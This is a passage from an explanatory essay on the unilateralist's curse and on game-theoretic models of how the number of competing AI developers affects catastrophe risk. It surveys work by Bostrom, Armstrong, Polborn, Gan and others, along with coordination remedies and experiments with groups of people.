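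The curse also works in reverse when one actor can block something that needs everyone's agreement. Their examples include the veto in the United Nations Security Council, which some members may use because they honestly think a resolution is harmful. A joint slowdown in AI development could have the same problem. Suppose an agreement needs the consent of five developers and its true value is +1. If each developer judges it alone, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is again 58%. Well-meaning developers would then be too slow to agree on a pause, as well as too quick to deploy.

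### When the errors are shared

These figures assume independent errors, but AI developers read the same papers, use similar tests and hire from one another. Suppose any two developers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, which means half of the variance in each error comes from a common source. For a system at −1, the chance that at least one of five developers deploys it falls from 58% to 41%, about the same as for three independent developers. With twenty developers, it falls from 97% to 65%, about the same as for six independent developers.

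If the developers' errors are identical, the chance of the mistake is 16%, whether there are five developers or one. The curse disappears because no developer is more optimistic than the others. But in those 16% of cases all five deploy, so there is no unaffected developer to contain the damage.

A shared belief can also be wrong in a predictable direction. If a popular safety test makes every system look one unit better than it is, each developer of the system at −1 has a 50% chance of deploying it. A lone developer would have the same 50% chance, so this danger does not come from the number of developers. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point in a footnote about optimism bias, which they treat as separate from the curse. If developers also make independent errors, the two problems compound, and the chance that at least one of five deploys the system is 97%.

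If everyone is too pessimistic, and so too reluctant to act, the curse may offset that reluctance for a while. "The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests that this is probably rare, and the chance of a mistaken act still rises as more actors join.

### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity, under which actors in this position should lower their willingness to act alone enough that the group no longer acts too often. The principle also applies to spoiling. They describe several ways to follow it, which differ mainly in how much communication they need.

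The obvious remedy is for the actors to share their data and reasoning. They can then combine their estimates and act only if the average is positive. Independent errors partly cancel, so the average of five estimates has a typical error of 0.45 instead of 1. But talking takes time, actors may not know who the others are, and sharing the information is sometimes dangerous. A developer that has found an easy route to a dangerous capability can't consult every rival without spreading it. People may also still disagree after hearing all the same evidence.

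Actors who can't talk to each other can still reason about their position. An actor's choice matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others presumably made lower estimates of the act's value. So each actor should ask how good the act would look if its own estimate were the highest in the group. Sensible bidders in auctions reason similarly when they bid less than they think the object is worth.

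Bostrom and colleagues work this out for a case in which good and bad acts are equally common and true values vary about as much as the errors do. A lone actor should then go ahead if its estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54. An actor whose estimate is exactly 0.54 should discount half of it as probable error, leaving an expected value of 0.27. Learning that the other actor's estimate was below 0.54 lowers the expected value to zero. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1.

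This calculation requires each actor to know roughly how many others there are, how large their errors are and that they reason in the same way. The paper expresses doubt that people can usually manage this, so it also suggests norms, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought," that restrict what an actor does but not what it believes.

One such norm is a majority vote among those who could act. Another gives the decision to a single member of the group. The choice of member hardly matters, and the paper uses the example of letting only the tallest decide. This removes the group's lean towards action, but it offers no protection if the tallest has poor judgement. If no real vote is possible, an actor can imagine one and go ahead only if it expects that most of the others would approve. That works less well when people overestimate how many share their views, but it should still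 restrain those who know they are the most enthusiastic.

The same assumptions give these results for five actors, where the threshold is about 1.13. The middle column gives the results for the harmful act if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

| Rule | Act at −1 goes ahead, independent errors | Act at −1 goes ahead, correlated errors | Act at +1 goes ahead, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
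| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | 41% | 99.99% |
| One actor decides for all | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| Each acts alone, but only above 1.13 | 8% | 6% | 95% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 11% | 97% |
| All act on the average estimate | 1% | 10% | 99% |

When developers' errors are independent, taking a majority vote or averaging their estimates nearly eliminates the harmful act and seldom blocks the good one. Correlated errors remove most of that advantage, because consulting other people's estimates helps only to the extent that their mistakes are different. In the example of the misleading safety test, where everyone overestimates by one unit, a majority vote and an average would each approve the harmful system half the time. Developers who adopt the principle of conformity therefore also need some evaluators who don't rely on the usual tests.

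Existing institutions can help prevent developers from deciding alone. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms. The suspension held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the research. The authors also recommend deferring to laws and customs that prevent people from acting alone. A national law may only move the problem from developers to countries, though, because the country with the most favourable view of the technology will be the first to permit it.

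Any vote also requires a decision about who may vote. Counting only those able to act is simple, but it may bias the result, because people who thought the act a bad idea may never have acquired the means to do it. In AI, a vote among frontier developers would leave out researchers who avoided frontier development because they considered it too dangerous, as well as nearly everyone the decision affects. The paper also considers whether some of those able to act should be excluded. If four nations agree to abide by a vote and a fifth intends to go ahead regardless, it seems unfair to let the fifth help decide what the others do.

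### Have mavericks mostly been right?

Bostrom and colleagues raise two objections to their own principle of conformity. The first is that progress has often depended on people who ignored the majority. Under the principle, Galileo should perhaps have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the view that the Earth goes round the Sun, and they admit that this implication is embarrassing. The 2016 version of the paper replaces Galileo with Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably opposed publication.

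One of their answers is that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the more numerous ones who did harm. A few of those who did harm are well known, such as the landowner who released rabbits in Australia. Another answer is that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse happened to bring them closer to the right amount of independent action. In that case the curse was real but useful, and whether to correct for it now depends on whether people are still too deferential. The authors suspect that scientists no longer are, since science now rewards originality and being first.

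The working paper also answers that the good outcomes may have been luck, even though they continued for centuries. If the outcomes of all those independent acts depended on whether science and innovation are good for people, then humanity made one large bet and won, but winning once doesn't show that the bet was wise. This matters for AI because a long record of successful technologies is weak evidence that the next one will turn out well if it differs in the respect that decides the outcome.

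The other objection is that conformity helps groups that are already powerful to coordinate. The 2013 paper imagines a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by leaving. Everyone outside the cartel is better off if each boss leaves whenever he likes. The paper answers that much depends on who counts as a member of the group. Ellsberg would have lost a vote among officials with security clearances but might have won one that included the American public. The 2016 version keeps this answer but drops the objection about powerful groups. That objection is still serious for AI, because a rule that leaves decisions to the leading companies as a group could protect their position as well as the public.

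In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford colleague of the three authors, accepted their mathematics but questioned how often it matters. He pointed out that societies already manage many such situations without needing individuals to reason perfectly. A city that tried to alter the world's climate on its own would face other governments and long international negotiations. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the problem. Entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people think worthless, and although most fail, society gains from their attempts.

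Armstrong concluded that the curse deserves attention mainly in three situations: rare but extreme harms, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. He said future AI, unlike the AI of 2016, fits all three. He also thought large technology companies need to be more careful than small ones, because they can release a product to so many people at once that regulators may be unable to remove it afterwards. By his argument, the curse is less of a concern in general but still largely applies to AI, and a practical question is whether any later stage would catch a developer's mistake.

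*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, adds people such as Harriet Tubman, who helped slaves escape, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of nuclear attack to be false, to the list of beneficial mavericks. It argues that conformity, loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back everywhere, so a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. In the few areas that need special caution, such as weapons technology, it says people already understand the dangers well and altruists acting alone are a minor factor. It concludes that people who want to stop something should argue from its specific harms.

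The demand for specific arguments is fair, but the claim that people already understand the dangers doesn't carry over to advanced AI. In the survey cited earlier, AI researchers' estimates of existential risk varied enormously, and disagreement that large drives the curse. The historical record is also biased in the post's favour, because nobody would have survived to record an independent act that ended civilisation. One commenter suggested that acting alone may be good until suddenly it isn't, because a technology can now end civilisation. Another replied that people in every age could have said the same about their own time.

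According to another comment on the post, if most people take their opinion from one guru, their agreement amounts to only one judgement, and the dissenting minority may have thought about the question more independently. Good group decisions need people who disagree in private, but pressure to conform in action can easily become pressure to conform in thought. The commenter advised people to think unilaterally and act multilaterally, which is close to the authors' own slogan. For AI developers, this would mean publishing dissenting safety assessments but waiting for joint approval before deployment.

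### Rational actors would not follow their own estimates

In the basic model, actors ignore what they could infer from their position. Game theorists object that rational actors wouldn't do this, building on work about juries. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) studied juries that must be unanimous to convict. A single juror can then prevent a conviction, just as a single developer can end collective restraint. They showed that strategic jurors may vote against their own reading of the evidence, and that a unanimity rule can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals.

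To apply the argument to the curse, suppose any one of five actors can carry out an act that is equally likely to be good or bad. Wrongly acting and wrongly holding back are equally harmful, so each actor wants to go ahead if the act is more than 50% likely to be good. Each receives a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, that is correct 75% of the time. If everyone acts on a favourable signal, an actor that gets one should notice that its choice matters only if the other four hold back, which means they all received unfavourable signals. With one favourable signal and four unfavourable ones, the act is only 3.6% likely to be good, so the actor should hold back. Everyone following their own signal therefore can't be an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone).

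But if everyone reasoned like this, nobody would ever act, and the others' failure to act would no longer be evidence that the act is bad. An actor with a favourable signal would then again think the act 75% likely to be good, and should go ahead. Actors can resolve this by going ahead only sometimes after a favourable signal, with a probability that makes the act exactly 50% likely to be good when nobody else has acted. That probability is 43% for five actors and 15% for fifteen.

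Bostrom and colleagues had already described almost the same case in a footnote. Their actors see a green light that is correct 75% of the time, and the larger the group, the less likely each actor should be to act on it.

| Number of actors | Bad act happens, all follow their signals | Bad act happens, rational actors | Good act fails to happen, rational actors | Majority vote is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
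| 3 | 58% | 44% | 11% | 16% |
| 5 | 76% | 43% | 14% | 10% |
| 15 | 99% | 43% | 18% | 2% |
| Very many | 100% | 42% | 19% | 0% |

Rational actors therefore avoid the worst of the curse. As their number grows, the chance that at least one of them does the bad act tends towards 42%, whereas with naive actors it tends towards 100%. The drawback is that rational actors miss good acts in up to 19% of cases.

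A very large group of rational actors is still wrong about 31% of the time on average, while a single actor that followed its own signal would be wrong 25% of the time, whether the act was good or bad. The group would therefore do better to let one member decide. A majority vote would do far better still, at least when the signals are independent. When actors are rational, adding more of them doesn't make disaster certain, but they still lack the information they would gain by talking to each other.

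The 42% figure also depends on the signals being yes-or-no. In the earlier model, estimates vary in how favourable they are, and an actor can choose to act only on an unusually favourable one, so at least one of five actors with a threshold of 1.13 does a harmful act with a value of −1 in only 8% of cases.

Some evidence suggests that people reason in this way. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three or six people in a laboratory. Under the unanimity rule, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. Group decisions fitted the theory less well. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* challenges the original model by adding mistrials and communication between jurors, both of which occur in real juries. Communication is the more important addition for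 AI, since developers can exchange safety findings before they decide. Later experiments have tested the unilateralist's curse more directly.

The curse can still do harm among AI developers. The rational strategy requires each developer to treat its rivals' restraint as evidence that its own safety assessment is wrong. A developer that instead sees restraint as timidity or a market opening will behave like the naive actors in the table.

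### Companies that also want to make money

In the models, every actor wants only the common good, and the principle of conformity applies only to people with that motive. A company that also wants revenue has another reason to deploy. According to a passage on Willison's blog (2026), developers recoup much of a frontier model's training cost in the first few months after release, so every week of delay is expensive.

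The model can represent this as a private benefit that each company adds to its estimate. If the benefit is worth 0.5 on the same scale, a company deploys whenever it estimates the public value above −0.5. For a system whose true public value is −1, this raises the chance that at least one of five companies deploys it from 58% to 84%. With a benefit of 1, the chance is 97%, and a lone company deploys the system half the time.

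A private benefit also makes some of the remedies fail. If five companies vote on the same system and each has a private benefit of 1, each has a 50% chance of voting yes, and the majority has the same chance of approving it. Without the private benefit, the majority would approve it only 3% of the time. Voting cancels out mistakes that differ between voters, but not an interest they all share. To correct for that interest, the vote would have to include people who don't profit from the decision.

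Bostrom and colleagues also assume that the value of an act is the same whoever does it. A company that believes it is safer than its rivals will reject this assumption, because it thinks its own deployment would replace a worse one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models actors with this belief and finds that the more they fear a catastrophe, the sooner they are willing to act. The paper calls this a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but in the original model the mistakes are random and nobody wants to act before anyone else. Here the motive is fear of a rival, and several companies may each believe they are the safest, although at most one can be right.

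Finally, the models leave out what a developer loses by holding back while others go ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported that leading American developers increasingly agreed that progress might soon have to slow, but that none could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow progress. Developers in that position might agree completely about the danger and still deploy, so sharing their safety assessments would not be enough to stop them.

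## How competition changes each developer's care

A developer's care may depend on how many rivals it has. The per-developer risk is then a function of N, and the formula for the aggregate risk becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − p(N))^N

If rivalry makes each developer's risk grow in proportion to the number of developers, so that it is 0.5% with five and 1% with ten, then going from five to ten raises the aggregate risk almost fourfold, from 2.5% to 9.6%. Additional developers can also make each one more careful. But when the risks are small, the aggregate risk falls only if each developer's risk drops by a larger factor than their number rises, so each of ten developers would have to be less than half as risky as each of five.

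Economists and philosophers who have modeled such races disagree about whether p rises or falls with N, mostly because they make different assumptions about what triggers the catastrophe.

### When only the winner's safety counts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the probability of disaster depends directly only on the winner's precautions, which is the first-system assumption.

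A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number μ describes how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. At μ = 2, the gap between the most and least capable possible teams counts for twice as much as abandoning every precaution. When μ is close to zero, skill hardly matters, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

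Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. The paper suggests that AI researchers at the time were close to this position, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ, however many teams there are. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is δse/μ. Lowering safety also raises the risk of disaster by δ if the team wins, which has probability 1/N, so the expected loss is δ/N. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(eN) and a disaster risk of 1 − μ/(eN), or zero if μ is at least eN.

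Each team takes less care in a larger field because its own carelessness is less likely to matter. The gain from cutting a corner stays the same, while the cost shrinks with 1/N. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
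| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Information makes the race more dangerous here. A team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind does the same to stay ahead. Teams with no information are always the safest, though the order of the other two columns can reverse when enmity and μ are both low.

Enmity between teams matters as much as the number of teams. If five teams know nothing about any team's capabilities, reducing their enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk of catastrophe from 60% to 20%. Removing two of the teams while leaving enmity at 1 would lower it only to 33%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams to reduce both enmity and the number of teams.

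Extra teams do no harm in two situations. The first is when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Every team then takes full precautions as long as there are no more than μ/e teams, which is four when μ = 2 and e = 0.5. The second is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. With e = 0.5, five teams are more dangerous than two at μ = 2 (a 44% risk of catastrophe against 19%) but safer at μ = 5 (1.3% against 3%). Five teams become safer than two at a μ of about 3.8, or about 7.3 with full enmity.

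Outside these situations, adding developers raises the risk even though only the first system counts, because a winner that had to beat nine rivals will have taken fewer precautions than one that had to beat a single rival.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI (artificial general intelligence) first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of the pool goes into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and the risk of catastrophe once it arrives is higher.

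The paper also identifies a critical market size, the number of firms above which the expected value to them of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative. Firms still race when the market is larger than this. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

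In a hypothetical example, success is worth 6 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 10, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Building AGI has an expected value of −2 even for the winner, so every firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if others will build it anyway, at the same risk, a firm can expect −5 if it stays out and −4.4 if it joins as one of five evenly matched competitors, so it does better by joining.

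*The Suicide Region* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model of two players who each choose when to deploy. Ruin falls on both players no matter who causes it, so it does not affect their decision, and they deploy early even when deploying has a negative value. The paper proposes making a developer privately liable for the cost of ruin. No court could collect damages after an extinction, so the liability would have to apply earlier, for instance to near misses.

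Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it raises the risk of catastrophe only when the number of firms exceeds the critical market size. With fewer competitors, Dziuda says, firms have room to pursue both safety and capability, so extra resources can make them safer. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk when there are many firms and increase it when there are few. A regulator would need to know whether the industry is above the critical size, and that depends on quantities as uncertain as p itself.

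The result about splitting a fixed pool of resources applies most directly when engineers leave one company to found another, or when a regulator breaks up a large laboratory. It applies less directly to a newcomer with its own money and chips, because such a newcomer also increases the industry's total resources.

### One danger threshold for everyone

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had earlier reached almost the opposite conclusion. In his model, as applied to AI, each developer chooses how much to let its system do independently. More freedom makes a stronger product, but beyond some unknown threshold the technology destroys everyone. Because the threshold is the same for all developers, the danger depends only on the developer that gives its system the most freedom.

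The developers compete for a prize. Each gets π if it wins, 0 if it survives without winning, and −1 if there is a catastrophe. Any developer that is more careful than the least careful one can take less care without raising the risk of catastrophe, so in equilibrium they all take the same level of care (the same x). That level depends on the developer with the highest π, since it is the first to be tempted to take even less care.

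Suppose N developers are at the same level and one of them gives its system 1% more freedom. The number α describes how decisive an advantage is. The developer's chance of winning, which was 1/N, rises by about α(N − 1)/N² percentage points, and winning is worth π. Against this, the developer puts at risk everything it gains from surviving: the loss of 1 that it avoids, plus its expected share of the prize, π/N. Dividing the gain by what is at stake gives the temptation to loosen:

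απ(N − 1)/N² ÷ (1 + π/N) = (N − 1)απ / (N(N + π))

The developers can stay at their current level only if a 1% increase in freedom would lower everyone's chance of survival by a percentage at least as large as the temptation.

The temptation is απ / (2(2 + π)) with two developers and 2απ / (3(3 + π)) with three. The first is larger when 9 + 3π > 8 + 4π, that is, when π < 1. In that case the temptation is greatest with two developers, and each further developer reduces it. At π = 1, two and three developers tie at α/6. The temptation is greatest with three developers when π is between 1 and 5, and with four when π is between 5 and 11.

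The temptation falls because a small step is less likely to beat many rivals than to beat one, while dying is just as bad for a developer however many others die too. The prize share at risk, π/N, shrinks as developers join. This makes each of them more reckless, but the effect is weak when π is small. A developer with π = 1 would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and a coin flip between winning and catastrophe. Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse such a bet, so he considers π below 1 a mild assumption.

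The assumption that π is below 1 is less mild if developers dislike one another. In the first model, a developer gets 1 for winning, 1 − e if a rival wins and 0 in a disaster, where e is the level of enmity. On Polborn's scale, π is then e/(1 − e), which is below 1 only if enmity is below 0.5. At an enmity of 0.9, π is 9 and the risk of disaster is higher with four developers than with two.

The formula also accounts only for small changes in how much freedom a developer gives its system. One of Polborn's examples has α = 30, so that even a small lead is close to decisive, and π = 0.1, with danger rising in proportion to freedom. For ten developers, the formula gives a 21% chance of catastrophe. But any one of them would then gain by giving its system a tenth more freedom, which would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 66%. The safest equilibrium in which no developer would gain from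 such a jump has a 34% chance of catastrophe, compared with 42% for two developers. Extra developers still lower the risk in this example, but by much less than the formula implies.

A newcomer may also be more eager than the existing developers. With α = 3, two developers whose π is 0.1 create a risk of 6.7%. If three more join and one of them has a π of 0.5, all the others match the level that developer is tempted to, and the risk rises to 18%. The benefit of a larger field depends on the most reckless developer already being in it.

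Complete recklessness by every developer is always an equilibrium in this model. If one developer is completely reckless, the danger is already at its maximum, so the others gain nothing by being careful. Polborn assumes that developers will settle on the safest equilibrium, which seems easier for two developers than for twenty.

### Why the models disagree

| Model | What triggers the catastrophe | What each developer chooses | As the number of developers rises |
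|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The first AI is unsafe | How much safety to give up for speed | The winner is usually less careful |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | AGI arrives with too little safety | How to divide resources between speed and safety | More of a fixed pool goes into speed |
| Polborn | The least restrained developer crosses a shared threshold | How much freedom to give its system | Everyone is more careful beyond two, if π is below 1 |

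In Armstrong's race, a developer's carelessness does no harm if it loses, so adding developers makes each one's carelessness less likely to do harm. In Polborn's model, a developer can lose the contest and still destroy the world, so adding developers doesn't reduce the danger of carelessness in this way, but it does shrink the gain from a small step. The first disagreement is whether a system that doesn't win can still cause a catastrophe. If it can, Polborn's account of the incentives is more plausible.

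More careful developers don't necessarily make a safer world, however. Polborn's threshold is a perfectly shared cause, so the aggregate risk is the same as one developer's risk. Suppose instead that each developer's system has its own unknown threshold, and that crossing any one of them is enough for a catastrophe. A developer would face the same temptation as before, because it can't affect the danger from the others and only cares about the prize if they all avoid a disaster. But now the risks compound. With α = 1, π = 0.5 and danger rising in proportion to freedom:

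| Developers | Risk from each developer | Aggregate risk, one shared threshold | Aggregate risk, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 17.4% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 6.8% | 29.6% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 4.1% | 34.3% |
| 20 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 36.8% |

With ten developers, each is less than half as risky as each would be with two, but if their thresholds are separate, the total risk is twice as high. The temptation eventually falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of developers. That is just enough to stop the total risk from climbing towards 100%, and in this example the total levels off at about 39%.

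Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds the same combination in a model where laboratories choose how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. If each laboratory adds its own fixed hazard, the competitive incentive to go faster depends on N in the same way as Polborn's temptation, with π as the prize divided by the value of a surviving company. Gan sets that ratio at 3, and the incentive is strongest with three laboratories, as the formula predicts. Each laboratory may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises with each laboratory added, from one to five. Gan calculates this rise for his chosen values and doesn't claim that it holds in general.

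We can't put the risk from the race models directly into the aggregate formula as p(N), because only the winning team builds an AI. In Armstrong's model with five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 and no information, the winner has a 60% risk of causing a catastrophe. That is also the total risk, although compounding it over all five teams would give 99%.

### What rivals can see and whether they trust each other

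In the models above, developers mostly choose once, at the same time. Real developers watch each other, and the same number of them might race or hold back depending on what they expect the others to do.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. As in Polborn's model, the danger depends only on the leader's technology. When the danger is low compared with the profit from advancing, each firm continues whatever the other does. When the danger is relatively high, each prefers to stop if the other stops too. This second case fits statements the paper quotes from January 2026, in which Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused.

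In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even if the other holds back, so seeing the other stop gives it no reason to stop too. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that the AI race fits this description. If Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case describes the race correctly, reliable news about rivals could end it even where persuasion alone can't.

If each of two firms can see immediately when the other stops, neither advances beyond a certain limit. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. With more than two firms, each stop prompts the next until all have stopped. But if firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, they can keep each other racing forever, and disaster is then certain. Armstrong's result about the danger of information concerns information about rivals' capabilities, whereas the useful information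 here is whether they have stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each firm suspects that the other will never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. They prove this for two firms, but trust is probably harder to maintain in a larger group because it is more likely to include a firm that never stops.

Firms' expectations about each other can affect whether they race, even when they understand the danger well. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose their speed while safety research gradually catches up. The firms race if the danger is low. At intermediate levels, racing and slowing down together are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

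Similar technology can also make firms less careful. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can either deploy at once, when their systems may be unsafe, or test first and deploy later. Deploying first wins customers, and that advantage is worth most if both systems turn out to be safe, since a firm with an unsafe system has to withdraw it. The more alike the two technologies are, the more often both are safe, and the stronger the incentive to rush. Similar technology lowers the effective number of developers, but by this argument it can also raise p.

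Firms may instead wait too long, because each wants the other to deploy first and reveal whether the technology is safe. This happens when testing is imprecise and the technologies are very similar. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system without further harm, so their model fits ordinary product failures better than an irreversible loss of control.

### Fewer developers or a common rule

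The models give some reason to want fewer developers. A smaller field is less dangerous in most versions of Armstrong's race, in the model with a fixed pool and in Polborn's model when thresholds are separate. Mutual restraint is probably also easier to arrange among fewer developers. The Harris School of Public Policy article says that if one company credibly commits to more safety, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, however, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value of a surviving company, and they speed up if it is less. N is the number of laboratories, so the multiple is 3 for three laboratories, 15 for five and 80 for ten.

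But a binding rule on all of them would do far more than a merger. Gan calibrates his model to a scenario with three racing laboratories and a 75% chance of catastrophe. The scenario is an illustration, and he chose that figure rather than deriving it. For these comparisons the hazard doesn't grow just because there are more laboratories, so the differences come only from how hard they race:

| Arrangement | Chance of catastrophe |
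|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories racing | 81% |
| Three laboratories racing | 75% |
| One of the three slows to the rate the rule would set, and the others adjust | 57% |
| Two laboratories racing | 53% |
| Three laboratories under a common limit on capability research | 6% |

Going from three laboratories to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a common rule for all three lowers it by 69. The rule works so well because each laboratory can slow down without losing its place, and because it makes each one take the whole danger into account instead of a third of it.

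Better safety research reduces the risk less if developers can speed up in response. In Gan's scenario, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if laboratories kept to their old pace, but they speed up and the risk falls only to 66%. Requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk only to 54%, again because they speed up. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed.

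The strongest objection to having fewer developers is that it concentrates power. Whoever controls the only general AI could use it to dominate a government or a market, and rivals would have no comparable systems for resisting this, exposing mistakes or containing a failure. Naam's case for many developers rests on this fear. The race models can't be used to assess this objection, because they include only a catastrophe and a prize, and the prize is worth the same to society whoever holds it.

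The objection deserves more weight when the accident risk is smaller. If that risk is 75%, a merger that reduced it by 22 percentage points might justify a good deal of concentration. If the risk is 5%, the median in the survey of AI researchers, a merger could reduce it by at most five points. A 5% chance that the merged project abused its power would cancel that gain, if the abuse were as bad as the catastrophe.

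A merger may not end the race either. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that can each speed up by taking resources away from managing risks. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks, both tend to speed up, and they can get stuck because neither gains by slowing down alone, although both would gain by slowing down together. When the perceived risks are larger, cooperation becomes more stable, though the countries may still race.

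Merging each country's companies into one national project would leave two racers, which might be more hostile to each other. In Polborn's formula, five developers with an enmity of 0.5 have a temptation of 0.13α, while two national projects with an enmity of 0.9 have a temptation of 0.41α, about three times as high. With separate thresholds, having fewer developers would offset much of this increase, but with a shared threshold the mergers would clearly increase the danger.

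A common rule avoids some of these drawbacks because it leaves several developers in place. It still needs an enforcer, who gains considerable power over the industry. Competition law is another obstacle, though Gan distinguishes an agreement about the pace of research from one about prices. Laboratories would also have an incentive to cheat, because one that secretly speeds up while the others comply gets ahead of them.

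Some measures reduce the pressure to race without reducing the number of developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve matters in some circumstances, partly by encouraging private competitors to take more care, even though it adds one to N. In Gan's model, laboratories slow to the pace of the common rule if they all publish every capability finding immediately, because none can then get ahead. In practice, publication is delayed, and companies would withhold some findings. Publishing would also give capability findings to foreign rivals and anyone else able to use them, so the number of developers could grow even as the existing ones became more careful.

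## Experiments with people who can each act for everyone

The harm from the unilateralist's curse depends on how much people rely on their own judgement when any one of them can act for the whole group. Experimenters can test this by giving each member of a group different information, letting any member act for everyone, and comparing the results with the best the group could have done.

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct tests, in eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary ones with 847. Some presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges, while others were economic games with members of the public. The people who could each impose an event on the group shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it. The paper's real example is horsepox, a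 relative of smallpox. One team of researchers synthesised the virus and published its genome, which made the decision for everyone, including any scientists who would have held back for fear of misuse.

In the experiments, people often imposed an event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But they disliked being the only person responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, so they sometimes declined to impose an event that looked good. The first tendency was usually stronger, and people imposed events too often.

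### A game with two boxes

One of the economic games shows how the researchers can define "too often". Baldava reconstructed it in *Unilateralist* in 2025, as a computer simulation for a course at the Santa Fe Institute. A reward is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens A unless at least one player imposes B.

Each player privately receives a signal that points to one of the boxes. The signal's strength, between 51% and 100%, is the probability that this box holds the reward, based on that signal alone. Players can't compare signals. Each sets a threshold in advance and imposes B if they receive a signal for B that is at least that strong.

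A lone player should act on any signal for B. In a group, the others' restraint counts as evidence against B. If every player uses a threshold t, written as a fraction, each holds back with probability t² when B is the right box and t(2 − t) when A is. Each other player's restraint therefore multiplies the odds on B by t/(2 − t). The best common threshold is the one at which a player who just meets it finds the two boxes equally likely:

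t/(1 − t) × (t/(2 − t))^(N−1) = 1

For three players the answer is about 0.74. A signal of that strength favours B by 2.9 to 1, but the restraint of each of the other two players multiplies those odds by 0.59, making them even.

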